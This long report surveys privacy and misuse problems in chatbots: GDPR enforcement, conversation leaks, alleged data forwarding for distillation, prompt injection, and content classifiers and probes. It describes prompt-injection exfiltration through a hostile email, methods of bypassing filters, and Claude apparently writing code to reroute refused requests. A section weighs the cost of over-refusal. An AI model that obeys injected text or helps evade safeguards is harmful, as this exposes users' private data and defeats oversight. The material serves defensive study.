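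Applying these rights to a trained model raises the question of whether the model itself contains personal data. Google says in its VaultGemma paper that a model does not hold a copy of its training text, but can sometimes generate parts of it because it has memorised certain attributes. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024. Under this opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying the people in that data or extracting their data is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

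Regulators have to decide case by case whether a model counts as anonymous. Cooper and colleagues' distinction between text a model has memorised and text someone could realistically recover could help, because a passage that would take longer than the age of the universe to extract poses little risk through a chatbot. This argument is weaker for an open-weight model, whose users can inspect its weights and probabilities directly. Strong test results or a differential privacy guarantee would support a developer's claim of anonymity, but the developer would still have to justify using the data for training.

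The Board accepted that a company's "legitimate interest" can sometimes provide this justification. The company must show that its purpose is lawful, that it needs the personal data to achieve it, and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. Training a model unlawfully may also make its later use unlawful, unless the model is anonymous. Regulators can go as far as ordering the company to delete the model.

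In December 2024, Italy tried to enforce the GDPR against OpenAI with a €15 million fine. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first GDPR fine on generative AI. The regulator said OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It also objected to OpenAI's privacy information, its lack of age checks and its failure to notify the regulator of a March 2023 data breach.

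The Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's challenge, annulled the whole decision, including the fine, on 18 March 2026 because the wrong regulator had made it. Under the GDPR, a company deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main European base. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision, so the court held that Italy should have transferred the case.

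The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, so the annulment is not evidence that the training was lawful. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations (*Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order*, 2026). In a commentary for the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026), a writer who had questioned the size of the fine still argued that the findings against OpenAI were difficult to contest.

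Italy has continued to act against other chatbot companies. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the regulator fined the operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000 in July 2026. The regulator's findings included shortcomings in the company's privacy information and in its protection of children.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has more influence over the largest companies because many have their European base there, and it can intervene before they train a model. On 4 December 2026, its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) announced that several companies had planned to train models on data that AI agents extracted from private messaging services, but agreed not to after discussions with the regulator. This protects the people in those messages better than a later promise of unlearning, because a model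 cannot memorise text it was never trained on.

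## Personal data leaked from conversations and connected assistants

Users also give chatbots personal information directly, by pasting in contracts, medical results and e-mails from other people. The text travels from the user's device to the provider's servers, which usually store it with the account. Staff or contractors may read some of it, and the provider may train on it, which is one way models memorise personal details. Outside companies may handle payments, usage statistics or the answer. Data has leaked at each of these stages.

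### Leaks on the user's side

Some leaks happen before a message reaches the provider. In December 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported that a group of browser extensions, including a free privacy tool, was copying people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. The extensions had more than eight million users in total, though some may not have used a chatbot.

Stolen passwords expose older conversations too. In 2023 another security firm, Group-IB, found saved ChatGPT logins in data that malware had taken from more than 100,000 devices over a year. Anyone who logs in to an account can read the conversations stored there, so the thieves did not need to break into OpenAI.

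Employees can also disclose secrets without any attack. In spring 2023, Korean media reported three such cases at Samsung's semiconductor business within about three weeks after it allowed staff to use ChatGPT. Two involved program code, and the third involved a record of an internal meeting. Samsung restricted the use of such tools that May, partly because it could not easily retrieve or delete what employees had sent. There is no public evidence that a competitor obtained the material.

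Cyberhaven, which sells software to prevent data leaks, estimated in 2023 that 11% of what employees pasted into ChatGPT was confidential. The company benefits from a high figure, and pasting a confidential document into a service the employer has approved might not break any rules.

### Faults and open databases

On 20 March 2023, a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a newly created conversation. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that ChatGPT kept user information in a temporary store to avoid querying the main database for every request. Many requests shared the same connections to this store, so if a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its answer could stay in the connection and go to the next person whose request used it.

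Usually the mismatch only caused an error message. But sometimes the leftover data matched the type the next request expected, so the software accepted it as valid. The fault had been rare until 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, when OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests.

The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, e-mail and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. Another subscriber could see them only by opening a misdirected confirmation e-mail or viewing a particular account page during those hours, and OpenAI believed that extremely few people were actually affected. It fixed the fault and added a check that stored data belongs to the user who requests it.

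A provider can also leave a database open to anyone. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that required no password and held more than a million log entries, including conversations and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. Wiz could not show whether anyone else had copied the data first.

### Human reviewers and public links

Providers have people read some conversations to check quality or investigate abuse. In 2025, Google told Gemini users that it could keep reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. It advised people not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. In August 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors working on Meta's chatbot had regularly seen users' names, phone numbers and email addresses. These reviewers had permission to read the conversations, but many users probably did not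 expect a stranger to do so.

Users can publish a conversation without fully realising it. ChatGPT lets them share a conversation through a link, and in 2025 it also offered a checkbox that let search engines find the linked page. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 such conversations through Google that July, some about mental health and other intimate subjects. OpenAI then withdrew the option and worked to remove the pages from search results. By then, a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations, according to 404 Media.

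Users had to tick the box, so this was a design failure rather than a security failure. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave users less warning. Forbes reported in August 2025 that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations after users pressed a share button. Removing a page from search results does not delete copies others have already made.

### Suppliers and business systems

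In November 2025 an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse customer activity on the website for its API. The data included customers' names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but not conversations, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers about phishing.

Anthropic had a comparable leak in 2026, caused by security researchers rather than criminals. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that AI agents run by the start-up Cathedral got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations, source code or model weights. Монахова gives the same account of what the agents did and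 did not reach in *ИИ-агенты стороннего стартапа взломали Anthropic*.

Agents run by Cathedral, a small company, were able to reach customers' details in under 12 hours. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and cut off the access the same day.

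The Mixpanel and Cathedral cases suggest that providers guard conversations more closely than ordinary business records. That limits the harm, but a provider's promise about conversations is little evidence that a customer's name and address are safe in its sales software.

### Conversations passed to a rival

In September 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of feeding their own users' conversations into Claude. It made the accusation as part of a wider complaint about distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic does not allow competitors to do it with Claude.

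| Developer | What Anthropic says it did with users' conversations | What they contained |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Sent requests for its Kimi models to Claude, showed users Claude's answers and saved some exchanges for training | Internal code and working login details from several large Chinese companies |
| DeepSeek | Did the same with selected requests from people using certain programming tools | Plans for a Chinese company's main AI programme; working login details for a Russian government database |
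| Xiaomi | Answered users with its own model, then replayed the saved sessions through Claude to produce training data | Names, contact details and company data of hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages |

In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly passed on almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A single programming task can generate many requests, so the number of people involved was probably much smaller. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over three months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek over two weeks. These totals cover distillation of every kind, so they are not counts of leaked conversations.

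The leaks could also affect people who had never used these chatbots. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. If the account is accurate, data about that person's movements went to Moonshot and then to an American company, whose investigators studied the exchange.

Anthropic is well placed to know what arrived on its own servers, but it knows less about what its rivals told their customers. In one passage of its report, Anthropic says that the developers rerouted requests without users' knowledge or permission, but in the section on Moonshot it acknowledges that it does not know whether the company notified its customers. Anthropic also competes with all three developers and wants to stop them from learning from Claude. Outsiders cannot inspect the traffic.

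*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that, among the accused companies, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called American accusations of distillation baseless. But the ministry was answering US officials, and news of its reply appeared on 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report, so the reply did not address the claim about users' data.

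A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu argued that Anthropic had used the label "distillation attack" for three separate matters: breach of contract, fake accounts and the forwarding of users' requests without their knowledge. The distinction is useful because forwarding a customer's password to a third party is a privacy problem even if nobody trains on it, while whether a competitor may train on Claude's answers is a dispute between companies.

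The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that the regulator summoned all seven developers named in Anthropic's report and questioned staff at the two under investigation. As of 22 September, it had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. The investigation began because of Anthropic's report, so it does not yet independently confirm the report's findings.

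Anthropic also alleges that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries.

### Prompt injection

A connected assistant can leak data that its user never typed into a chat. To summarise the day's e-mails, for example, it has to read messages from strangers, any of which may contain a prompt injection. The model receives both the messages and the user's request as text and has no completely reliable way to tell an instruction from material it should only read.

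To steal private data through a connected assistant, an attacker usually needs the assistant to read text the attacker can influence, have access to something private, and be able to send information out. An assistant that reads strangers' e-mails but cannot communicate with anyone else may still produce a false summary, but it cannot easily pass the mailbox's contents to a thief. An assistant can send information out without writing an e-mail, because even a request for a web page carries some information to whoever runs the site.

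Radware, a security company, demonstrated the danger in 2025 with ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and connected accounts to write reports. If a user had linked a Gmail account and asked the agent to research the inbox, a single hostile e-mail could make the agent send personal details from other messages to an attacker. The user did not have to open the e-mail or click on anything. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's network would not have detected the transfer.

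OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings that September. Radware had attacked its own test account and knew of no real victims, so its demonstration shows that such a theft was possible but not how often criminals had tried it. By September 2026, Anthropic was listing prompt injection against OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, among the methods of opportunistic data thieves, but it did not say how many cases there were.

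Anthropic has published measurements of how often these attacks work. In August 2025 it tested an early version of Claude's browser extension on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% with them. In a different test that November, an automated attacker that adjusted its methods succeeded 10.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with older defences, and 1.4% against Claude Opus 4.5 with newer ones.

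These are a provider's tests of its own products, and newer models have since replaced both models tested. The two tests differ, so their figures are directly comparable only within each test. They show that defences can cut the success rate of attacks to a small fraction of what it was. But an attacker can send the same e-mail to many people. If 10,000 assistants read it and 1.4% follow its instructions, 140 people may lose data. Anthropic said that a rate of about 1% still left a meaningful risk, and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

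Because the model may sometimes obey the wrong person, limiting what it can do is a more dependable protection. A company can let an assistant read one folder instead of a whole mailbox, or require a person to approve each outgoing message. Approval works less well if the assistant asks so often that people stop reading the requests. Requiring approval also removes some of the convenience people wanted from the assistant.

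### Settings that reduce exposure

The major chatbots let users opt out of having their conversations used for training. In 2025, OpenAI trained on conversations from ordinary ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, but it excluded conversations from its business products by default. Opting out reduces the risk that a future model will memorise the text, but the provider can still store a conversation or read it during an investigation.

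Temporary chats keep a conversation out of the visible history, which helps if someone later steals the password. In 2025 OpenAI normally took up to 30 days to delete these chats from its systems. Users can also delete old conversations, cancel shared links, turn on two-factor authentication, and remove browser extensions they do not need.

The most reliable precaution is to leave sensitive details out of the chat. A tenant who wants help with a letter to a landlord can use invented names and add the real ones afterwards. Passwords and API keys never need to be in a chat, and a key pasted into one needs replacing like any other leaked key.

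林 recommends that companies also ask their suppliers which companies actually process requests, when the service switches to another model, where it stores data and whether it trains models on that data. If the supplier had lied, a written answer would not have stopped the forwarding that Anthropic alleges, but it would have given the customer a clear breach of contract to complain about.

### Deletion and investigation

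Deleting conversations quickly limits what a thief can steal. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats, and said it would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they did not. Someone who uses Claude the same amount every day would eventually have about 60 times as much text stored under the five-year limit.

But investigators need records, because misuse may become visible only across a long series of harmless-looking requests. Anthropic's policies in 2025 therefore allowed it to keep conversations that broke its rules for up to two years. Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their exchanges after answering. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said that researchers linked to states of concern had abused such agreements to evade its controls while doing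 biological work that could serve both medicine and weapons. It argued that providing access to these capabilities safely requires keeping at least some data.

A provider can also learn things from retained data that its users would never have chosen to reveal. Anthropic describes researchers who inadvertently disclosed secrets with "valuable defensive information". Access that helps a provider spot a weapons programme would also let it learn about a customer's unreleased product or a patient's illness, and users have to rely on the provider's rules and staff to keep these uses separate.

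One compromise is to have software check conversations without storing them. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reports that Anthropic has introduced a system for businesses that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This should expose less text to thieves and human readers. But investigators cannot go back to unsaved conversations when they later learn what an attacker was doing, and a customer whom the software wrongly flags has less evidence to dispute it.

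Courts can override a provider's deletion policy. In May 2025 an American court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users deleted, but not those of Enterprise and education customers. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

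The court then ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a judge upheld the order in January 2026. Rules on who may read the material reduce the danger to users. Removing names may not be enough, since Wen and Li's models could still recognise many speakers whose names the researchers had masked. The people in those conversations were not parties to the case, and most could not have known when they typed that a newspaper's lawyers might one day read what they wrote.

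## How content filters work and why they remain imperfect

A provider that stores few of its customers' conversations is less likely to detect misuse afterwards, so it depends more on stopping harmful requests as they arrive. To prevent misuse, developers can leave dangerous material out of the training text, train the model to refuse, and give it standing instructions. Once the model is in use, separate classifiers can check requests and answers, and small detectors called probes can monitor the numbers inside the model while it writes.

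### Removing harmful training data

If developers remove the details of an attack from the training text, the model cannot reproduce them, however someone words the request. This matters most for open-weight models, because people who download them can remove the other protections.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026, by removing security material from its training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company had seen this ability rise during training, although nobody had set out to teach the model to hack. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training text and security exercises in a later stage, then removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81%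 of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts.

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it could still do most of them. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. Other improvements in training had therefore added about 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed fewer than ten. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%.

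Removing security material from a model's training data probably has a limited effect because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming. A model that can repair a fault in a program also has much of the knowledge needed to exploit it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced systems, describes early evidence that removing certain data can prevent harmful abilities and preserve useful ones, but says it is unclear how precise the method can be. It may work better for knowledge found in a few specialised documents than for a general skill.

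### Training a model to refuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training a model to refuse harmful requests as the first line of defence, but as not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

A model can use the whole conversation, including any reason the user gives, to decide whether to refuse. This helps a nurse who asks about overdoses, but the model cannot check that the user is a nurse. In 2023 Derner and Batistič found that ChatGPT refused to write code related to a known software flaw, then supplied code to test for it after they gave a plausible reason. Security testers often have such a reason, so a model that ignored it would fail honest users.

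By 2026, open requests for help with crime often failed, but disguised ones could still succeed. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who was building spying software and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks across several sessions, and the user obtained parts of the toolkit. The nine-in-ten figure comes from one investigation, so it is not a general refusal rate.

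More capable models do not necessarily resist misuse better. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute found that the effort a company put into its defences mattered more.

### The provider's instructions

Standing instructions are the easiest protection to change because a provider can rewrite them without retraining the model, for example to stop a homework helper from giving medical advice. Companies that buy access to a model can add their own instructions.

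However, nothing forces the model to follow these instructions, and prompt injection exploits the same weakness. A user who gets a model to ignore its training may also get it to ignore its instructions. In Derner and Batistič's tests, ChatGPT seemed to gradually return to its normal refusals as a conversation grew longer. This helped the filters, but a provider's instructions could also lose their effect over a long conversation.

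### Classifiers that check requests and answers

A classifier is a separate model, so a user who gets the chatbot to break its rules still has to get past the classifier. Providers of leading models now use classifiers as standard.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers to filter content. Developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many sample requests and answers for each category. Software translates and rewords these samples and adds known methods of bypassing filters, and the classifiers learn from the results together with a pool of harmless material. When a new danger appears, the developers can add it to the list and retrain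 the classifiers.

Anthropic's first system used one classifier to check the request before the model answered and another to check the answer as it appeared. After each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the finished text was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a set threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Users don't have to wait for the whole answer to be checked, but they may read the start of it before the classifier stops it.

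The researchers also tried using a general-purpose model, given written instructions, as the classifier. It let more bypasses through, refused more harmless requests and cost more to run than the specially trained classifiers.

The second classifier in the two-classifier system checked the answer without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that testers could exploit this by making the question and the answer each look harmless on their own. Their replacement checks the two together. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious bypasses, but increased the computation needed for classification by 50%.

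They then reduced the computing required by checking in two stages. A small classifier screened all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one, which determined what to block. The small classifier could err toward flagging too much, because its false alarms used extra computing time but did not cause refusals by themselves.

A classifier covers only the subjects its developers have chosen, so one trained on weapons does little against phishing. It checks the current conversation but may have no access to the same person's other sessions, and it cannot detect or control what the person later does with the answer.

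### Probes that read the model's internal state

To produce each token, a model calculates a long series of intermediate numbers called activations, which it normally discards. Some patterns of activations are more common when the text is harmful, and developers can train a probe to recognise them. The simplest kind uses the formula

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations and w is a matching list of learned weights. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant b. The function σ converts the total into p, a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the probe classifies the text as probably harmful. One unusual word could push the value up by chance, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the totals over 16 tokens during training and used a similar running average afterwards.

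A probe adds very little computation because the model has already done most of what is needed. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* argues that users can disguise their words more easily than they can manipulate the model's activations. In tests, a probe that reads those activations and a text classifier tended to make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

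Researchers have also built probes to detect hacking. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) replayed attacks from the security company Gray Swan and estimated that probes would cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, a replay cannot show what the attackers would have tried after being blocked. According to the study, it is also often hard to distinguish defending a system from attacking one.

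A probe that reads a model's internal activations cannot distinguish a security tester from a thief if both send exactly the same text, because the model calculates the same activations for both.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 0.5% of the rest will block 950 malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are malicious (950/50,945).

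As in the example of a security service looking for opponents, there are so many harmless requests that those flagged by mistake outnumber the malicious ones. The share of malicious requests used here is invented, and with a higher share, a flag would be more likely to be correct.

A second check helps. Suppose a slower classifier re-examines every flagged request and clears 90% of the innocent ones, but also mistakenly clears 5% of the malicious ones. About 5,000 innocent and 900 malicious requests would remain blocked, so 15% of the flags would be right. That is much better for users, but a single flag would still be poor grounds for banning an account.

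The 50 malicious requests that got past the first filter also matter because people can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so someone who repeats much the same request will probably keep failing, while someone who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than this estimate.

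### How the classifiers performed

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, and estimated that 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

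The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Partial success is much less useful in a long technical process. If someone had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each question, their chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process would be 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). This again assumes that the answers are independent, which is doubtful, since a method that works once is likely to work again.

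The early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a public service. The researchers therefore built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons. In an automated test, it blocked more than 95% of bypass attempts, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

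The thousands of hours of human attack tested a much stricter predecessor, not this practical version. The 14% figure comes from attempts designed to get past Claude's training, so it does not mean that Claude answered most plain requests for help with weapons. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty programme, which paid people to break the first generation of classifiers, had produced one universal bypass.

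Cunningham and colleagues compared the original design with three successors. They counted a bypass as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost, compared with the original design | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
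| Original design: separate checks on request and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer checked together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the last system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, far less than the first did. In a month-long trial on real Claude traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. The drop is about a third if measured from the 0.073% that the researchers report for the original design. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less often.

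The evidence that the last system is harder to bypass is weaker, since it depends on very few cases. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious bypass in roughly 198,000 attempts. At the original design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions, the rewards and the models the classifiers protected also changed between some of the tests.

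Some bypasses also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of very difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one bypass method and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two methods suggests that attackers may find others that reduce accuracy less.

The software around a classifier can also fail. During the 2025 tests, a programming error made it look as if one participant had found a universal bypass. The classifier flagged the answers correctly, but the system continued to show up to 128 more tokens.

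### How long a bypass takes

Outside testers have had more success than the paid participants. UK AISI, whose report covers models released up to October 2025, found a universal bypass for every system it tested. For requests about biological misuse, however, bypasses became harder to find. An expert broke one leading system in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but a system released six months later took about 40 times as much effort, requiring more than seven hours and a new method.

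The comparison covers two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. UK AISI found that basic, widely available methods could still bypass other recent systems, and that bypasses were often much easier to find outside biology. Some models answered certain malicious requests without any bypass. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside their paid programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal bypasses for the two-stage system without the probe.

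Seven hours is a serious obstacle for someone acting on impulse but a minor one for a state agency. UK AISI expects that a beginner would need far longer than an expert. Once someone shares a working method, others can use it without repeating the work until the provider fixes the weakness, so the speed of repair matters as much as the difficulty of the first bypass.

### Why filters miss misuse

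Even with better technology, a filter cannot detect what someone plans to do with an answer, so it cannot fully separate legitimate from harmful requests for dual-use information. Anthropic observes that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, because skilled ones present their work as legitimate. Filters may therefore work best against the people least able to cause serious harm.

Even a user's honest explanation of a request may be misleading. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If such a researcher asked a chatbot for help today, their honest account of the project would sound harmless.

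In one of Anthropic's cases, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study toxins that might lead to medicines or to weapons. The classifier did not block most of this work because it was designed to keep beginners away from known weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

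Harmful activity can also be spread across requests that each look ordinary. A user in Russia used Claude to help obtain goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for government and defence customers. The work consisted of asking for prices, drafting tender documents and looking up suppliers, all routine purchasing tasks. Investigators recognised the purpose only when they read the requests together.

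A deceptive service can look ordinary from inside a conversation, as the dating-app network did. Another group built a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude would have refused a biology request, the platform sent it to another company's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this routing because the developers had presented it as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

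This case also shows that one provider's filter may only lead people to use a different model. That can still reduce the harm if the other model is less capable. A researcher planning risky experiments with bird flu viruses used only Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged that the help these models gave was mainly clerical and much more limited than what its best models could have provided.

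An open-weight model may have no provider to run a filter, and UK AISI points out that its developer cannot repair weaknesses in copies that people have already downloaded. Users may not need to remove the model's safeguards to misuse it. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 in 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block work on exploits or offensive cyber operations.

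### The case against stricter filters

Stricter filters mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. A model that refuses to discuss attacks cannot help the security testers companies hire. Chemists and biologists need to discuss dangerous substances, if only to handle them safely. A novelist may want to write a convincing poisoner, and a journalist may need to understand how a fraud works. Criminals can turn to an open-weight model instead, so a strict filter may hinder defenders more than attackers. In a related argument for releasing its models openly, Moonshot says defenders can use them to check old software that rarely gets a security review.

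Average refusal rates can hide this burden. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in wrongful refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. If one request in a hundred concerned chemistry and all the additional refusals fell on those requests, an average increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean that the filter wrongly refused an additional 38% of them. The real distribution was probably less extreme, but a provider that looks only at the average could overlook a group for whom its service has become much less useful.

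Defenders of filters reply that the trade-off between strictness and usefulness is not fixed. An early version of Anthropic's filter refused 44% of traffic, but within a year its successor refused only 0.05% and still withstood most attacks. Better training examples, especially of permitted content, can reduce wrongful refusals without letting more harmful requests through. A two-stage system can also check borderline requests more closely before refusing them.

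They can also argue that wrongful refusals usually do little harm compared with the harm a filter prevents. In the example of 10 million requests, the filter blocked about 53 innocent requests for every malicious one. If each wrongful refusal costs someone $1 in lost time, the filter is worthwhile only if a malicious request would have caused more than about $53 of damage on average. A request for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people would easily exceed that amount. A request for one phishing e-mail may not, because Heiding and colleagues estimate that the average message earns the sender less than $2, though a single request can produce many messages.

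This calculation favours strict filters for a narrow set of catastrophic dangers and more tolerant ones elsewhere. It also depends on the assumption that a blocked user gives up. If most malicious users get the same help from another model within minutes, the filter prevents much less harm but hinders honest users just as much. This objection is strongest where open-weight models are nearly as good as the leading commercial ones, and weaker where a commercial model can do something its rivals cannot.

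Some users have good reasons for making dangerous requests, so some providers offer verified access to people who can show who they are and why they need it.

### Offensive content

Racist, cruel or otherwise unethical output is the hardest category to define. Derner and Batistič pointed out that such text can incite hatred, damage reputations and distress readers. The remarks about an ethnic group that they obtained from ChatGPT are a clear example, but many cases are harder to judge.

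Developers can describe weapons content fairly precisely by naming substances and stages of production. Whether a remark is offensive depends much more on who makes it, to whom and why. A historian may need to quote racist propaganda, and a novelist may write dialogue for a bigoted character. Moderators need examples of abuse to recognise it, and victims may want to quote their abusers when describing it. A filter that looks for hateful terms could block all of these uses, yet miss a polite paragraph arguing that some group deserves fewer rights.

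Political and cultural disagreement makes filtering harder. One reader may see a joke about religion as an attack on believers, while another may see banning it as censorship. If two careful reviewers disagree about one message in five, a filter that must either allow or block each message will contradict one of them on every message in that fifth. More data and a larger classifier cannot solve this, because someone first has to decide whose judgement the classifier should learn.

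Success is also difficult to measure. Sharma and colleagues could compare an answer about weapons with a list of technical details that an unprotected model had supplied. No comparable list exists for insults, and a single sentence may be enough to hurt someone. People therefore have to judge many of the examples. Derner and Batistič warned that labelling harmful replies by hand was tedious and could affect workers' mental health.

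A model usually adds little to one person's ability to be offensive, since anyone can write an insult. It matters more when someone wants thousands of abusive messages, or when a company's chatbot abuses a customer unprompted. These cases call for different rules. To limit bulk harassment, a provider can check how many messages someone produces and whom they target. It can also hold its own chatbot to a stricter standard of courtesy than it applies to fiction a user has requested.

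## Detection, restricted access and law beyond the filter

Investigators can catch some of the misuse that a filter lets through, because they can read months of activity and compare accounts. Providers can also limit who uses their most capable models, and banks, app stores and courts can act where a provider has no control.

### How an investigation works

A request that a filter blocks can start an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military institute, so investigators looked further and found a platform that sent life scientists' refused requests to another company's model.

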